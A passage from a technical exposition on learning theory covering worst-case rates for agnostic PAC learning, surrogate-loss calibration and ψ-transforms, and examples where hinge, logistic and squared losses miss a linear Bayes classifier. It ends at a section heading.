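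If the coins have total probability q and are nearly fair, L is about q/2. Each coin gets about nq/V tosses, so the hardest bias is of order √(V/(nq)). Wrong choices matter only on the fraction q of inputs, so the excess risk is of order q√(V/(nq)) = √(qV/n), the same order as √(LV/n). Devroye and Lugosi prove this bound for every learner once n is at least a few times V/L. The bound shrinks with L, and at L = 0.01 it is a fifth of its value at L = 0.25.

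The bias cannot exceed 1/2, so this calculation fails when nL is of order V or less. The worst-case excess risk is then of order V/n. At L = 0, each input determines its label, and the only difficulty is that some inputs never appear in the sample. Suppose each of the V − 1 rare inputs has probability 1/n. Each is missing from the sample with probability about 1/e, and the learner must then guess its label. This gives an expected risk of about (V − 1)/(2en), which is 0.00018 for V = 11 and n = 10,000.

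Zero-error realisability (the assumption that L = 0) therefore removes the n^(-1/2) worst case, but the weaker assumption that the class contains the Bayes classifier does not.

For a long time nobody knew whether a learner could match these lower bounds for every L. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) proved that no method that always outputs a member of F, including minimising training mistakes, can match them when L is small. Such methods miss the bounds by a factor of order √(ln(1/L)), which is only about 2 at L = 0.01 and 3 at L = 0.0001. Their algorithm avoids this factor by combining several members of F. It looks for pairs of nearly optimal classifiers that disagree on many inputs, then trains one rule for the inputs where every pair agrees and another for the rest. It is optimal except when L is very small.

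Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, closed the remaining gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of their learner over L is at most a constant times

√(L(V + ln(1/δ))/n) + (V + ln(1/δ))/n

This bound matches the lower bounds for every L, so the worst-case rate for classes of finite VC dimension is now settled. But the constant is 700 million. With V = 1, L = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 only at about 2 · 10^17 examples, so it can't be used to estimate how much data a learner needs.

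### Three meanings of "optimal"

When authors write that n^(-1/2) is optimal or that nothing can improve on it, they may mean one of three things.

They may mean that uniform convergence is never faster than n^(-1/2). Even for one function, the average loss over n samples fluctuates by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm* (Mendelson, 2008) uses a quantitative central limit theorem to show that, for large n, this average falls below its expected value by at least a constant times σ/√n with probability at least 1/4. The largest gap between average and expected loss over F is at least as big as the gap for any one function, so it cannot shrink faster than n^(-1/2).

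As the previous section noted, this limits only a method of proof. Suppose F contains a perfect classifier and a useless one that errs on half of all inputs. The useless classifier's training error differs from its true risk by about 0.4/√n on average. But the perfect classifier makes no training mistakes, so a learner that minimises them can choose the useless one only if it also makes none, which happens with probability 2^(−n).

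For classification, the coins prove the stronger claim that no learner can guarantee a faster rate over all distributions. We choose the worst distribution after fixing the class, the sample size and the learner, and it changes with n. The coin with P(Y=1) = 0.525 is difficult at n = 100, but at n = 10,000 the difficult coin has P(Y=1) = 0.5025. Devroye and Lugosi point out that the bad distributions in their bounds also vary with n. The coins therefore do not show that any single learning curve falls like n^(-1/2), and for one fixed biased coin the majority vote's excess risk falls exponentially.

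Calling n^(-1/2) the worst case may also mean that one particular algorithm, empirical minimisation, can be that slow. This is true in the coin problem because no learner is faster. The claim is more interesting in problems, such as those Mendelson studied, where some other learner is faster or the labels contain no noise.

### Targets halfway between two functions

Mendelson considers a learner who observes the exact values of an unknown target function T at n random inputs and wants the function in the class F that is closest to T, for example in mean squared difference. Even when F is very small, empirical minimisation is slow if the set of possible targets is convex, contains F, and includes some T with more than one best approximation in F.

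The target T itself is harmless, since choosing either of its best approximations costs nothing. The difficulty comes from targets close to T. Let f* be one of the best approximations, and move the target slightly towards it:

T_λ = (1 − λ)T + λf*

f* is now the unique best approximation, but only by a small margin. Mendelson shows that when λ is a suitable constant times 1/√n, the excess risk of the empirical minimiser is at least c/√n with probability at least 1/12.

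For example, suppose two inputs, a and b, are equally likely. The class contains only f*, which is 1 on a and 0 on b, and f₁, which is 0 on a and 1 on b. The target T is 0 on both inputs, so both functions have a mean squared error of 1/2. If the target is instead T_λ, which is λ on a and 0 on b, the error of f₁ exceeds that of f* by λ.

The learner chooses f₁ when a's outnumber b's in the sample by more than roughly λn. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √n, so this happens often when λ = 1/√n. At n = 100 and λ = 0.1, the learner chooses f₁ about 14% of the time and has an expected excess risk of 0.014. If λ stays at 0.1 while n grows, the probability of this mistake falls exponentially. The coin problem works the same way, except that here the randomness is in the inputs. The fair coin corresponds to T because both constant classifiers are equally good for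 it, and the hardest coins are slightly biased.

Mendelson's general proof compares f₁ with the functions whose true excess risk is much smaller than 1/√n. The excess loss of f₁ has an average of order λ, but its variance does not shrink with λ. With probability at least 1/4, its sample average is therefore below zero by at least a constant times 1/√n. The functions with much smaller excess risk must lie close to f*. Their losses are so similar to the loss of f* that, with probability at least 5/6, none of their excess losses has a sample average that far below zero. Both events occur together with probability at least 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, and the empirical minimiser then has an excess risk at least of order 1/√n.

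The proof needs a loss that depends on distance in a suitably round normed space, so it covers the squared loss but not the 0-1 loss. It also needs F to be a Donsker class, meaning the central limit theorem holds uniformly over F.

A near converse holds for the squared loss. Mendelson's earlier work gives rates faster than n^(-1/2) when F is small and all possible targets stay a fixed distance away from any function with several best approximations in F. *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2007) contains a related result for a fixed distribution. If the risk has a unique minimiser over a Donsker class, the excess risk of empirical minimisation typically falls faster than n^(-1/2).

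*Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2010) shows that having more minimisers makes the problem worse. For the squared loss, it replaces the unspecified constant in the lower bound with one that grows with the richness of the set of functions that are equally good for T, measured by the expected maximum of Gaussian variables with the same covariances as the functions' excess losses. This expected maximum is 0.56 for two independent standard Gaussians and 3.2 for a thousand, which fits the intuition that with more near-optimal functions, one is more likely to look best by chance. The bound also includes a factor that can be small when many other functions are close to f*, but Lecué and Mendelson suspect this factor is an artefact of the proof.

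Some of this slowness is specific to learners that must choose a member of F. In the two-input example with λ = 0.1, f* has a risk of 0.405, but the average of f* and f₁ has a risk of 0.205. This average is not in F, so empirical minimisation cannot select it. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, analyse a method that divides F into cells, finds the empirical minimiser in each, and takes a weighted average of the results. For the squared loss and classes of VC type, the method's excess risk is at most of order (V/n) log(n/V), even when F is not convex. Averaging does not help with the coins, because the two-point argument applies to every learner.

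### Classes too rich for n^(-1/2)

The worst case considered so far ranges over distributions, for a class of limited size. For much richer classes, even n^(-1/2) is too optimistic.

A common measure of the size of F is its entropy at scale r, the logarithm of the number of balls of radius r needed to cover F. If the entropy grows like r^(−p) as r shrinks, the critical exponent is p = 2. Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher Averages and Phase Transitions in Glivenko–Cantelli Classes*, found the same threshold for the fat-shattering dimension, a related measure that extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. The Rademacher complexity falls like n^(-1/2) when this dimension's exponent is below 2, and can fall more slowly when it is above 2.

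For example, the class of functions of d variables with bounded derivatives of order k has exponent p = d/k, so it is too rich when k is less than d/2. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that, with the squared loss, their method has an excess risk of order n^(−1/p) or better for p above 2. With ten variables and a bound on first derivatives only, p is 10 and the guaranteed rate is n^(−1/10). Halving the bound on excess risk takes 1,024 times as much data at this rate, compared with four times as much at n^(−1/2).

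If the class contains the true regression function, E[Y|X], the guarantee improves to n^(−2/(2+p)), which is n^(−1/6) in this example. Halving the bound then takes 64 times as much data. This is still slower than n^(-1/2). A better algorithm would not always help, because for each p Rakhlin and colleagues construct a class on which no estimator can beat n^(−2/(2+p)). If the class need not contain the regression function, their lower bound for p above 2 is n^(−1/(p−1)), slightly below the upper bound of n^(−1/p). They left open whether any estimator can close this gap by returning a function outside F.

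Empirical minimisation may also not be the best method for such classes. *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that it achieves the minimax rate for Donsker classes but may not when p is above 2.

If the VC dimension is infinite, classification has no distribution-free rate. For any n, there are 100n inputs that F can label in every possible way. If these inputs are equally likely and their labels are chosen at random, a learner that sees n examples sees at most 1% of the labels, so its expected risk is at least 0.495, even though some classifier in F makes no mistakes. Devroye and Lugosi also conclude that no useful guarantee can hold for every distribution.

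Linear classifiers in infinitely many dimensions have infinite VC dimension, but the n^(-1/2) guarantee on hinge risk still holds for them when |w| ≤ B. The guarantee compares f̂ with the lowest hinge risk achievable under that weight limit. If the inputs are V perpendicular vectors of length 1, with V much larger than B², this lowest risk is close to 1, the hinge risk of scoring every input zero, so the learner can meet the guarantee and still classify no better than chance.

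## Hinge, logistic and exponential losses compared: from surrogate risk to classification error

A bound on surrogate risk is useful for classification only if it also limits the error rate, and how tightly it does so depends on the loss. If the hinge risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error rate is within 0.01 of the Bayes risk. If the exponential risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error rate is only guaranteed to be within 0.14 of the Bayes risk. Both guarantees are correct, but differences of this kind do not justify the conclusion Zhang and colleagues draw from them, that support vector machines approach the Bayes risk faster than logistic regression and AdaBoost.

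### The cost of a wrong sign at one input

Suppose the label at some input is +1 with probability η, and the classifier gives that input the score s. The expected surrogate loss there is

C_η(s) = η φ(s) + (1 − η) φ(−s)

Bartlett and colleagues write H(η) for the lowest value of this expression over all scores, and H⁻(η) for its lowest value over scores with the wrong sign, counting zero as wrong. A loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η ≠ 1/2.

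Input b from the first section has η = 0.6. Under the exponential loss, its best score is ½ ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.20, with an expected loss of 0.980. The best score with the wrong sign is 0, with an expected loss of 1, so the gap is 0.020. At input a, where η = 0.9, the gap is 0.4.

For a convex loss, calibration depends only on the behaviour of φ at zero. The slope of C_η at s = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and η is above 1/2, raising the score slightly above zero therefore lowers the expected loss. No score with the wrong sign can do the same, because convexity gives

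C_η(s) ≥ φ((2η − 1)s) ≥ φ(0)

whenever s and 2η − 1 have opposite signs. So H⁻(η) = φ(0), and H(η) is strictly lower. Bartlett and colleagues also prove the converse, that a convex loss is calibrated only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope.

A kink at zero is enough to break calibration. One example is the loss that equals e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) for positive margins. It is strictly convex and always decreasing, but for every η between 1/3 and 2/3 the best score is exactly zero, so even with unlimited data a learner could not tell an input with η = 0.6 from one with η = 0.4.

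### From one input to the error rate

Let θ = |2η − 1|, which is the amount that a wrong sign adds to the error probability at an input. For a convex calibrated loss, the least that a wrong sign can add to the expected surrogate loss at the same input is

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2)

This function is the ψ-transform. It is convex and equals zero only at θ = 0. For a non-convex loss, H⁻ replaces φ(0), and ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds the resulting gap.

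The inequality for a whole distribution takes one line. Let W be 1 at inputs where f has the wrong sign and 0 elsewhere, so that the excess classification risk is E[Wθ]. Then

ψ(R(f) − R*) = ψ(E[Wθ]) ≤ E[W ψ(θ)] ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality and ψ(0) = 0. The second holds at each input, because the excess surrogate loss is at least ψ(θ) where the sign is wrong and at least zero where it is right. The argument uses no property of the class F, the sample or the distribution.

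No other function of the surrogate excess can give a better bound. If all the probability is on one input with η = (1 + θ)/2, and that input gets a score of zero, which predicts −1, then the excess classification risk is θ and the excess surrogate risk is exactly ψ(θ). Bartlett and colleagues prove the corresponding result for non-convex losses, where the construction may need two inputs. They also show that a loss is calibrated if and only if, on every distribution, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum drives the classification risk to the Bayes risk.

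In this worst case, however, the classifier's score lies exactly on the decision boundary, at an input with the least favourable η. A trained classifier can have the same surrogate excess for other reasons, such as overconfidence on inputs it classifies correctly, and its error rate may then be much lower than ψ guarantees.

### The transform for four losses

For the hinge loss, C_η is linear between scores of −1 and 1, and the best score is the endpoint with the same sign as the more likely label. This gives H = 1 − θ and ψ(θ) = θ. For the squared loss, the best score is 2η − 1, so H = 1 − θ² and ψ(θ) = θ². For the exponential loss, H = √(1 − θ²).

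For the logistic loss, the best score is the log-odds ln(η/(1 − η)), and H is the entropy of the label. Zhang and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which makes φ(0) = 1, as for the other three losses. The last three columns of the table give the largest excess classification risk consistent with a given excess surrogate risk.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Surrogate excess 0.1 | Surrogate excess 0.01 | Surrogate excess 0.0001 |
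|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Squared | θ² | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Logistic (base 2) | about θ²/(2 ln 2) | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

Cutting the surrogate excess by a factor of 100 cuts the hinge guarantee by the same factor, but the other three by a factor of only about 10. Inputs a and b show why. A wrong sign at b adds a quarter as much as a wrong sign at a to both the error probability and the hinge loss (0.2 against 0.8 for the hinge loss), but only a sixteenth as much to the squared loss (0.04 against 0.64). A classifier can therefore have many wrong signs at ambiguous inputs and still have a squared risk close to the minimum.

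If no input is very ambiguous, the square root disappears. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds the classification excess by a constant times the surrogate excess when η stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2. For the exponential loss with η never between 0.4 and 0.6, this constant is about 50. Keeping θ in the proof, instead of replacing it with 1, reduces the constant to about 10. A surrogate excess of 0.0001 then guarantees a classification excess of at most about 0.001, compared with 0.014 in the table.

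Comparisons down a column should not be taken too seriously, because they depend on the scale of each loss. With natural logarithms, the logistic entry for 0.01 would be 0.14 instead of 0.12, although the trained classifier would be the same. Rescaling the loss does not change the exponent of θ, so the exponent is a better basis for comparison.

### The claim that support vector machines converge faster

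Zhang and colleagues build their comparison on this exponent. If ψ(θ) behaves like Mθ^a near zero, they define the consistency intensity I = 1/a and the conductivity S = M^(−1/a). An excess surrogate risk of order n^(−p) then gives an excess classification risk of order

S · n^(−pI)

The hinge loss has I = 1 and S = 1. The exponential and logistic losses have I = 1/2, with S = √2 and S = √(2 ln 2) respectively. Zhang and colleagues remark that p is "often" 1/2 in the worst case. If p = 1/2, the guaranteed rate is n^(-1/2) for the hinge loss and n^(-1/4) for the other two.

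At a rate of n^(-1/4), halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. If the surrogate excess were exactly 1/√n for every loss, guaranteeing a classification excess of 0.01 would take 10,000 examples with the hinge loss and 400 million with the exponential loss.

But these are upper bounds, and a worse upper bound does not mean that an algorithm is slower. Zhang and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work. Their theorem for comparing two losses also assumes that both surrogate excesses shrink at the same rate, but they omit this assumption from their conclusion about support vector machines. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) object on this ground in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*. They point out that smooth surrogates typically have a rate of 1/n, and that its square root is n^(-1/2), the same as for the hinge loss.

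For the biased coin of the previous section, the average loss of a constant score on the sample is C_η with η replaced by the observed fraction of +1 labels. For any calibrated loss, the score that minimises this average therefore has the sign of the majority label. Support vector machines, logistic regression, AdaBoost's loss and least squares all produce the same classifier from the same tosses, apart from ties.

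On the hardest coins, the hinge and squared losses differ only in their excess surrogate risk, which falls like n^(-1/2) for the hinge loss and 1/n for the squared loss. The ψ-transform converts both into the correct n^(-1/2) rate for excess classification error.

The same reasoning applies to any finite set of inputs if F contains all functions on it. The learner can then set each score separately, and every calibrated loss yields the majority label at each input that has one in the sample. Zhang and colleagues assume a universal class, so the choice between their losses makes no difference when there are finitely many inputs. The losses can produce different classifiers when a limited class forces the learner to trade off fit at one input against fit at another.

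### Logistic regression with few and many features

Linear logistic regression is such a limited class, and there too the surrogate excess can fall like 1/n. Suppose the log-odds of the label really are a linear function of d features, with d fixed. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, recall the classical result that 2n times the excess logistic risk then approaches a χ² distribution with d degrees of freedom. For large n, the excess is therefore at most

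(d + 2 ln(1/δ))/n

with probability about 1 − δ or more. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0016. The logistic transform in natural logarithms is about θ²/2, so the excess classification risk is at most 0.057. With 40,000 examples it is at most 0.028. Four times the data halves the bound, as with the hinge loss. When the log-odds are not linear, the estimation error still falls like 1/n, but its limiting distribution changes and an approximation error remains.

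The 1/n rate holds only when the sample is large enough for the problem. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the two labels in the sample, the logistic loss has no minimiser, because lengthening a separating weight vector always lowers the loss. When d grows in proportion to n, this happens with probability close to 1 once d/n passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the length of the true weight vector, which measures how strongly the features determine the label. An earlier guarantee for Gaussian features is larger than d/n by a factor of that length cubed, which is 1,000 when the length is 10. Chardon and colleagues improve this dependence, but note that some exponential dependence on the length is unavoidable if one assumes only that the features have light tails.

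The transform can also be loose when the signal is strong. A strong signal makes the direction of the weight vector easier to learn, but the fitted vector may be much too long, which puts the predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The excess length raises the logistic risk but leaves the classification error unchanged, because the predicted signs stay the same.

For classes too large for the 1/n rate, the guarantees do favour the hinge loss. The earlier bounds for linear functions with |w| ≤ 10 did not depend on the number of features, and with 10,000 examples they were nearly equal, at 0.50 for hinge and 0.47 for logistic. If each loss satisfies its own version of surrogate realisability, the bounds on excess classification risk are 0.50 for hinge and 0.88 for logistic. With a million examples they are 0.05 and 0.30. In this setting the argument of Zhang and colleagues is sound as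 a comparison of guarantees, but it does not establish that logistic regression makes more mistakes.

### Transforms that follow no power law

The definitions of I and S rely on ψ behaving like a power of θ near zero. Zhang and colleagues state as a lemma that this holds for all convex calibrated losses. Their proof works when ψ has a positive slope at zero. When the slope is zero, they observe that ψ shrinks faster than θ and infer that it must shrink like θ^a for some a above 1, but this does not follow.

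A counterexample is easy to build, because convexity of φ hardly restricts ψ. Take any continuous, even, convex function ψ on the interval from −1 to 1 that is zero only at zero. The loss

φ(m) = ψ(1) − m + max_t (t m − ψ(t))

with t between −1 and 1, is convex, non-negative and calibrated, and its transform is ψ. Now choose ψ(θ) = θ e^(−1/θ) for positive θ. It shrinks faster than every power of θ, so no a and M exist. A surrogate excess of 0.01 allows a classification excess of 0.30, and reducing the surrogate excess to 0.0001 only brings this down to 0.14. With a surrogate rate of n^(-1/2), the guarantee improves only logarithmically in n.

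Nobody would train with this loss. The power law holds for the hinge, squared, logistic and exponential losses, so the gap in the lemma does not affect their rates.

Another of the paper's results fails for a more important reason. Zhang and colleagues raise the hinge loss to the power 1 + Δ, for which ψ(θ) is about θ²(1 + Δ)/(2Δ) for small θ. The coefficient of θ² grows without limit as Δ shrinks. They set Δ = 1/n² and obtain a classification rate of n^(−5/4) with no assumption about noise. This rate is impossible because no learner can guarantee better than order n^(-1/2) on all the coins.

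The mistake is to use the approximation where it is inaccurate. For fixed Δ it is accurate when θ is small enough, but this range shrinks with Δ. The exact transform ψ is convex with ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1, so ψ(θ) ≤ θ, and the bound on classification excess is at least the surrogate excess. At n = 100 and a surrogate excess of 0.1, the approximation gives a bound of 0.0045, but the exact bound is at least 0.1.

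### Why curvature at zero produces the square root

The missing condition in the power-law lemma concerns the second derivative. Near a score of zero, the expected loss at an input with η = (1 + θ)/2 is approximately

φ(0) + θ φ′(0) s + ½ φ″(0) s²

The best score is −θφ′(0)/φ″(0), and it lowers the expected loss by

θ² φ′(0)² / (2 φ″(0))

This gives θ² for the squared loss and θ²/2 for both the exponential loss and the natural-log logistic loss, in agreement with the exact transforms. Mao and colleagues make the argument rigorous by proving that if φ is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a nonzero slope and a positive second derivative at zero, then ψ lies between two positive multiples of θ² for small θ. They prove the same growth for multi-class losses, including the cross-entropy loss used to train most neural-network classifiers.

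Frongillo and Waggoner had already shown that the bound can be no better than a square root for similar losses. In their proof, they fix the score at the boundary between two predictions and move the label probabilities towards a tie. The classification excess then shrinks in proportion to the distance from the tie, but the surrogate excess shrinks in proportion to the square of that distance. They also showed that every consistent surrogate made of finitely many linear pieces, such as the hinge loss, has a linear bound.

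Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, study a family of losses that runs from logistic-like to hinge-like:

φ(m) = (1/γ) ln(1 + e^(γ(1 − m)))

A larger γ makes the loss closer to the hinge, with a sharper bend at m = 1. The second-derivative formula gives ψ(θ) ≈ θ² e^γ/(2γ) as θ → 0, so every member of the family has a square-root bound in that limit. But at γ = 10, this behaviour appears only for θ below about 0.00005. At θ = 0.1, the exact transform is 0.074, compared with 0.1 for the hinge loss and 0.005 for the natural-log logistic loss. This smooth loss therefore has an almost linear bound for practical purposes.

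A sharper bend takes more computation. Mahdavi and colleagues analyse an accelerated gradient method whose optimisation error after k steps is at most γB²/(k + 2)², where B limits the norm of the scoring function. Raising γ by a factor of 100 therefore takes about ten times as many steps to reach the same bound. Their bound on the surrogate estimation error also grows with γ. They balance these effects by letting γ grow as a power of n. For nearly separable data and moderate sample sizes, they obtain classification rates better than n^(-1/2).

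One step in their analysis is wrong as stated. For a surrogate excess of u, they bound the classification excess by

u + u ln(1/u)/(1 + γu)

For fixed γ this is nearly linear in u, which contradicts the square-root growth. For example, at γ = 1, a single input with η = 0.543 and a score of zero has a surrogate excess of 0.010 and a classification excess of 0.086, but the formula allows only 0.056. The proof derives a sufficient condition for an inequality and then treats it as a necessary one. The rates at moderate sample sizes still hold, because γ grows like a power of n there and the exact transform is close enough to linear. But the step cannot support the paper's result for larger samples, where γ is fixed.

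### Smooth losses with a linear bound

A convex loss can be both smooth and have a linear bound, although several papers took results like those above as evidence that it must give up one or the other. In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) construct such a loss for any prediction problem with finitely many possible labels and predictions. They start from a standard loss, such as the logistic, and add the Bayes risk of the target problem to the entropy that generates that loss.

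With two classes, the construction yields a loss that is a straight line near zero:

φ(m) = ln 2 + (1 − m)/2 for m between −1 and 1

The loss continues smoothly into logistic tails beyond this interval, with φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(1 − m)) for m above 1. Its second derivative is zero at m = 0, so the theorem of Mao and colleagues does not apply. The transform is θ/2 plus the logistic transform, so a surrogate excess of 0.01 guarantees a classification excess of at most 0.02. A smooth loss can therefore have a linear bound if it has no curvature at the boundary between the two predictions.

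The factor in the linear bound is at most the number of possible predictions, which is 2 here but can be much larger in other problems. If each example has ten yes-or-no labels, there are 1,024 possible predictions. When the target loss counts the wrong labels, Cao and colleagues use its structure to reduce the factor to at most 11.

Their new loss still cannot improve on the hinge loss in the worst case. When n is large, every learner has an expected classification excess of at least about 0.17/√n on one of the two hardest coins. By the ψ inequality and Jensen's inequality, its expected surrogate excess on that coin is at least ψ(0.17/√n). This bound exceeds 0.08/√n for the new loss, which therefore cannot have a 1/n surrogate rate over all coins. For the squared loss, the bound is only 0.03/n, which is consistent with its 1/n rate.

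Unlike the hinge loss, the new loss is also smooth, which gradient methods can exploit, and its minimiser determines the label probabilities. If the best score s is above 1, then η = 1/(1 + e^(1 − s)), whereas the best hinge score is 1 for every η strictly between 1/2 and 1.

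## A linear Bayes classifier that squared loss fails to find: what realisability has to mean

Even when the class F contains the Bayes classifier and the loss is classification-calibrated, the learner can end up with a different classifier however much data it has. In this section's main example, a linear rule attains the Bayes risk of 0.1, but the linear function with the lowest squared risk is wrong half the time. The estimation error shrinks at the usual rate, but an approximation error in the surrogate risk remains even though F contains the Bayes classifier.

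### Where the argument needs realisability

The ψ-inequality needs a small excess surrogate risk over R_φ*, but uniform convergence controls only the excess over the best function in F. The surrogate approximation error makes up the difference:

ψ(R(f̂) − R*) ≤ [R_φ(f̂) − inf_F R_φ] + [inf_F R_φ − R_φ*]

Surrogate realisability makes the second bracket zero, which is exactly what the argument needs.

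Zhang and colleagues drop this bracket after assuming only classifier realisability. This step is invalid because classification risk depends only on the sign of f, while surrogate risk also depends on its size. If f has the Bayes risk, so do f/100 and any function equal to f at some inputs and to f/100 at others. Their surrogate risks differ, and F may contain only functions whose surrogate risks are far above R_φ*.

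Zhang and colleagues also call their class universal, meaning that it contains the Bayes classifier for every distribution. Even with such a class, minimising squared loss may not find the Bayes classifier. For example, a class could have four functions on two equally likely inputs, one for each pattern of signs. The function that is positive on both inputs gives each a score of 0.1, and the one that is negative on both gives each −0.1. The two mixed functions give a score of 1 to the input they label +1 and −0.1 to the other. If η = 0.9 at both inputs, the Bayes classifier is the function that is positive on both, with a squared risk of 0.85. Each mixed function has a squared risk of 0.785, so the learner eventually chooses one of them and has an error rate of 0.5. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses lead to the same mistake.

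The inference does hold for some classes. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2024) distinguishes restrictions on a classifier's prediction set, the set of inputs it labels +1, from restrictions on the functional form of f. If F contains every function whose prediction set is on a permitted list, and the Bayes classifier's prediction set is on that list, then F also contains the scoring function that minimises the surrogate risk, because calibration gives that function the same signs as the Bayes classifier. Linear functions do not form such a class, since changing the size of a linear function at one input changes it at others.

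### Least squares on six points

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) gives a sample of four examples that exploits this. One is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), for a small γ > 0, and all four have the true label +1. We add their mirror images through the origin, with true label −1, and flip each label with probability 0.1. The eight examples are equally likely, but two of the inputs appear twice, so there are six distinct inputs. F contains all linear functions f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. An intercept would make no difference, because by symmetry the best intercept is zero.

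The Bayes classifier is the sign of x₁, which is linear, and its risk is 0.1. A mirror image with the opposite label has the same margin as the original, so the surrogate risk can be computed from the four original examples alone. Setting the derivatives of the squared risk to zero gives

(1 + 3γ²) w₁ + 3γ² w₂ = 0.8 (1 + 3γ)

3γ² w₁ + 27γ² w₂ = 0.8 · 3γ

The factor 0.8 is the average noisy label of an example whose true label is +1. At γ = 0.05, the solution is w ≈ (0.90, 1.68). The scores are 0.90 at (1, 0), 0.46 at (γ, 5γ) and −0.04 at (γ, −γ). The last score has the wrong sign, and that point and its mirror image carry half the probability. The error rate is therefore ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.5.

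Long and Servedio call (γ, 5γ) the "puller" and the two copies of (γ, −γ) the "penalizers". Raising w₂ increases the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's score. When all the scores are near zero, the puller therefore has a larger effect on the loss than the two penalizers combined.

More data makes the failure more likely. By a normal approximation, the chance that sampling error leads least squares to classify every input correctly is roughly 9% with 100 examples and about one in 100,000 with 1,000. Least squares is minimising squared risk correctly, since the minimum in F is 0.743 and every linear function with the right signs has a squared risk above 0.751.

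A function would need a score of 0.8 on all four original examples to reach R_φ* = 0.36, and no linear function has this. The surrogate approximation error is therefore about 0.38. The ψ-inequality for the squared loss then bounds the excess classification risk by √0.38 ≈ 0.62. The actual excess is 0.4, so the inequality holds but is not very informative.

The penalisers get the wrong sign whenever w₂ exceeds w₁. Substituting the solution turns this condition into 24γ² + 10γ < 1, which holds for every γ below 1/12. At γ = 0.1, least squares classifies all six inputs correctly, although the surrogate approximation error is still 0.34. Surrogate realisability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the learner to approach the Bayes risk, and a large surrogate approximation error does not prove that the classifier is bad.

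Squared loss fails here because it penalises scores above 1. To give the puller and the penalisers a score of 1, a linear function needs w = (20, 0), which gives the input (1, 0) a score of 20 and a squared loss of 361. Label noise does not cause the failure. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, proved that flipping each label with probability q multiplies the least-squares weights by 1 − 2q and changes no sign. With clean labels the solution here is (1.13, 2.10), which misclassifies the same inputs.

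### The other losses on the same points

The hinge, logistic and exponential losses do not penalise large correct scores, and with clean labels they lead to the right classifier. With 10% label noise they fail too. The table gives the results at γ = 0.05, and its last column shows the value of γ below which each loss misclassifies the penalisers.

| Loss | Minimiser w | Score of penalisers | Lowest surrogate risk in F | R_φ* | Fails for γ below |
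|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (0.90, 1.68) | −0.04 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| Hinge | (1.00, 3.80) | −0.14 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.052 |
| Logistic | (2.92, 3.54) | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.057 |
| Exponential | (1.27, 2.01) | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.074 |

All four classifiers have an error rate of 0.5.

Noise matters for the last three losses because it makes the best score at (1, 0) finite. A tenth of the labels there are −1, and a score of 20 would incur a large loss on each of them. The learner therefore keeps w₁ moderate, whatever γ is. When γ is small, γw₁ is then close to zero, so the puller's score is about 5γw₂ and the penalisers' is about −γw₂. These scores have opposite signs, and the learner has to choose which to make positive. Let C(s) be the expected loss at a score s for an input whose true label is +1. Starting from w₂ = 0, the total loss of the three examples changes with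 γw₂ at the rate

5 C′(0) − 2 C′(0) = 3 C′(0)

This is negative for every convex calibrated loss, so w₂ becomes positive and the penalisers get the wrong sign. The argument works for any such loss with a finite best score. The squared loss has one even without noise, so it fails on clean labels too.

With less noise, the points must be closer to the boundary for the failure to occur. For the hinge loss and a flip probability q, the penalisers get the wrong sign when γ is below both 5q/(12(1 − 2q)) and 1/6. The first threshold is 0.052 at 10% noise but only 0.0043 at 1%. Any nonzero noise can therefore cause the failure, but at 1% noise most inputs must be more than a hundred times closer to the boundary than the rest.

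Manwani and Sastry give a simpler example for the hinge loss, with inputs on a line at 5, 10 and 11. The true labels are −1, −1 and +1, and noise flips 30% of them. Any threshold between 10 and 11 gives the Bayes classifier. Minimising the hinge loss puts the threshold at 8, which misclassifies the input at 10. Least squares puts it at about 10.1 and classifies all three inputs correctly. So neither loss is safer than the other for every distribution with a linear Bayes classifier.

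They also tested the effect on the Iris flower data, where a linear rule separates one species from the other two. They trained on noisy labels and measured accuracy on the clean ones. With 30% of labels flipped, a support vector machine's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 83.7%, and logistic regression's fell from 98.7% to 90.1%. Least squares started lower but fell only from 92.7% to 90.1%, which is consistent with their theorem. A slow random search that minimises the 0-1 loss directly stayed at about 97%. The data set has only 150 flowers, so some of the decline is probably estimation error that would disappear with more data.

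### How the three assumptions are related

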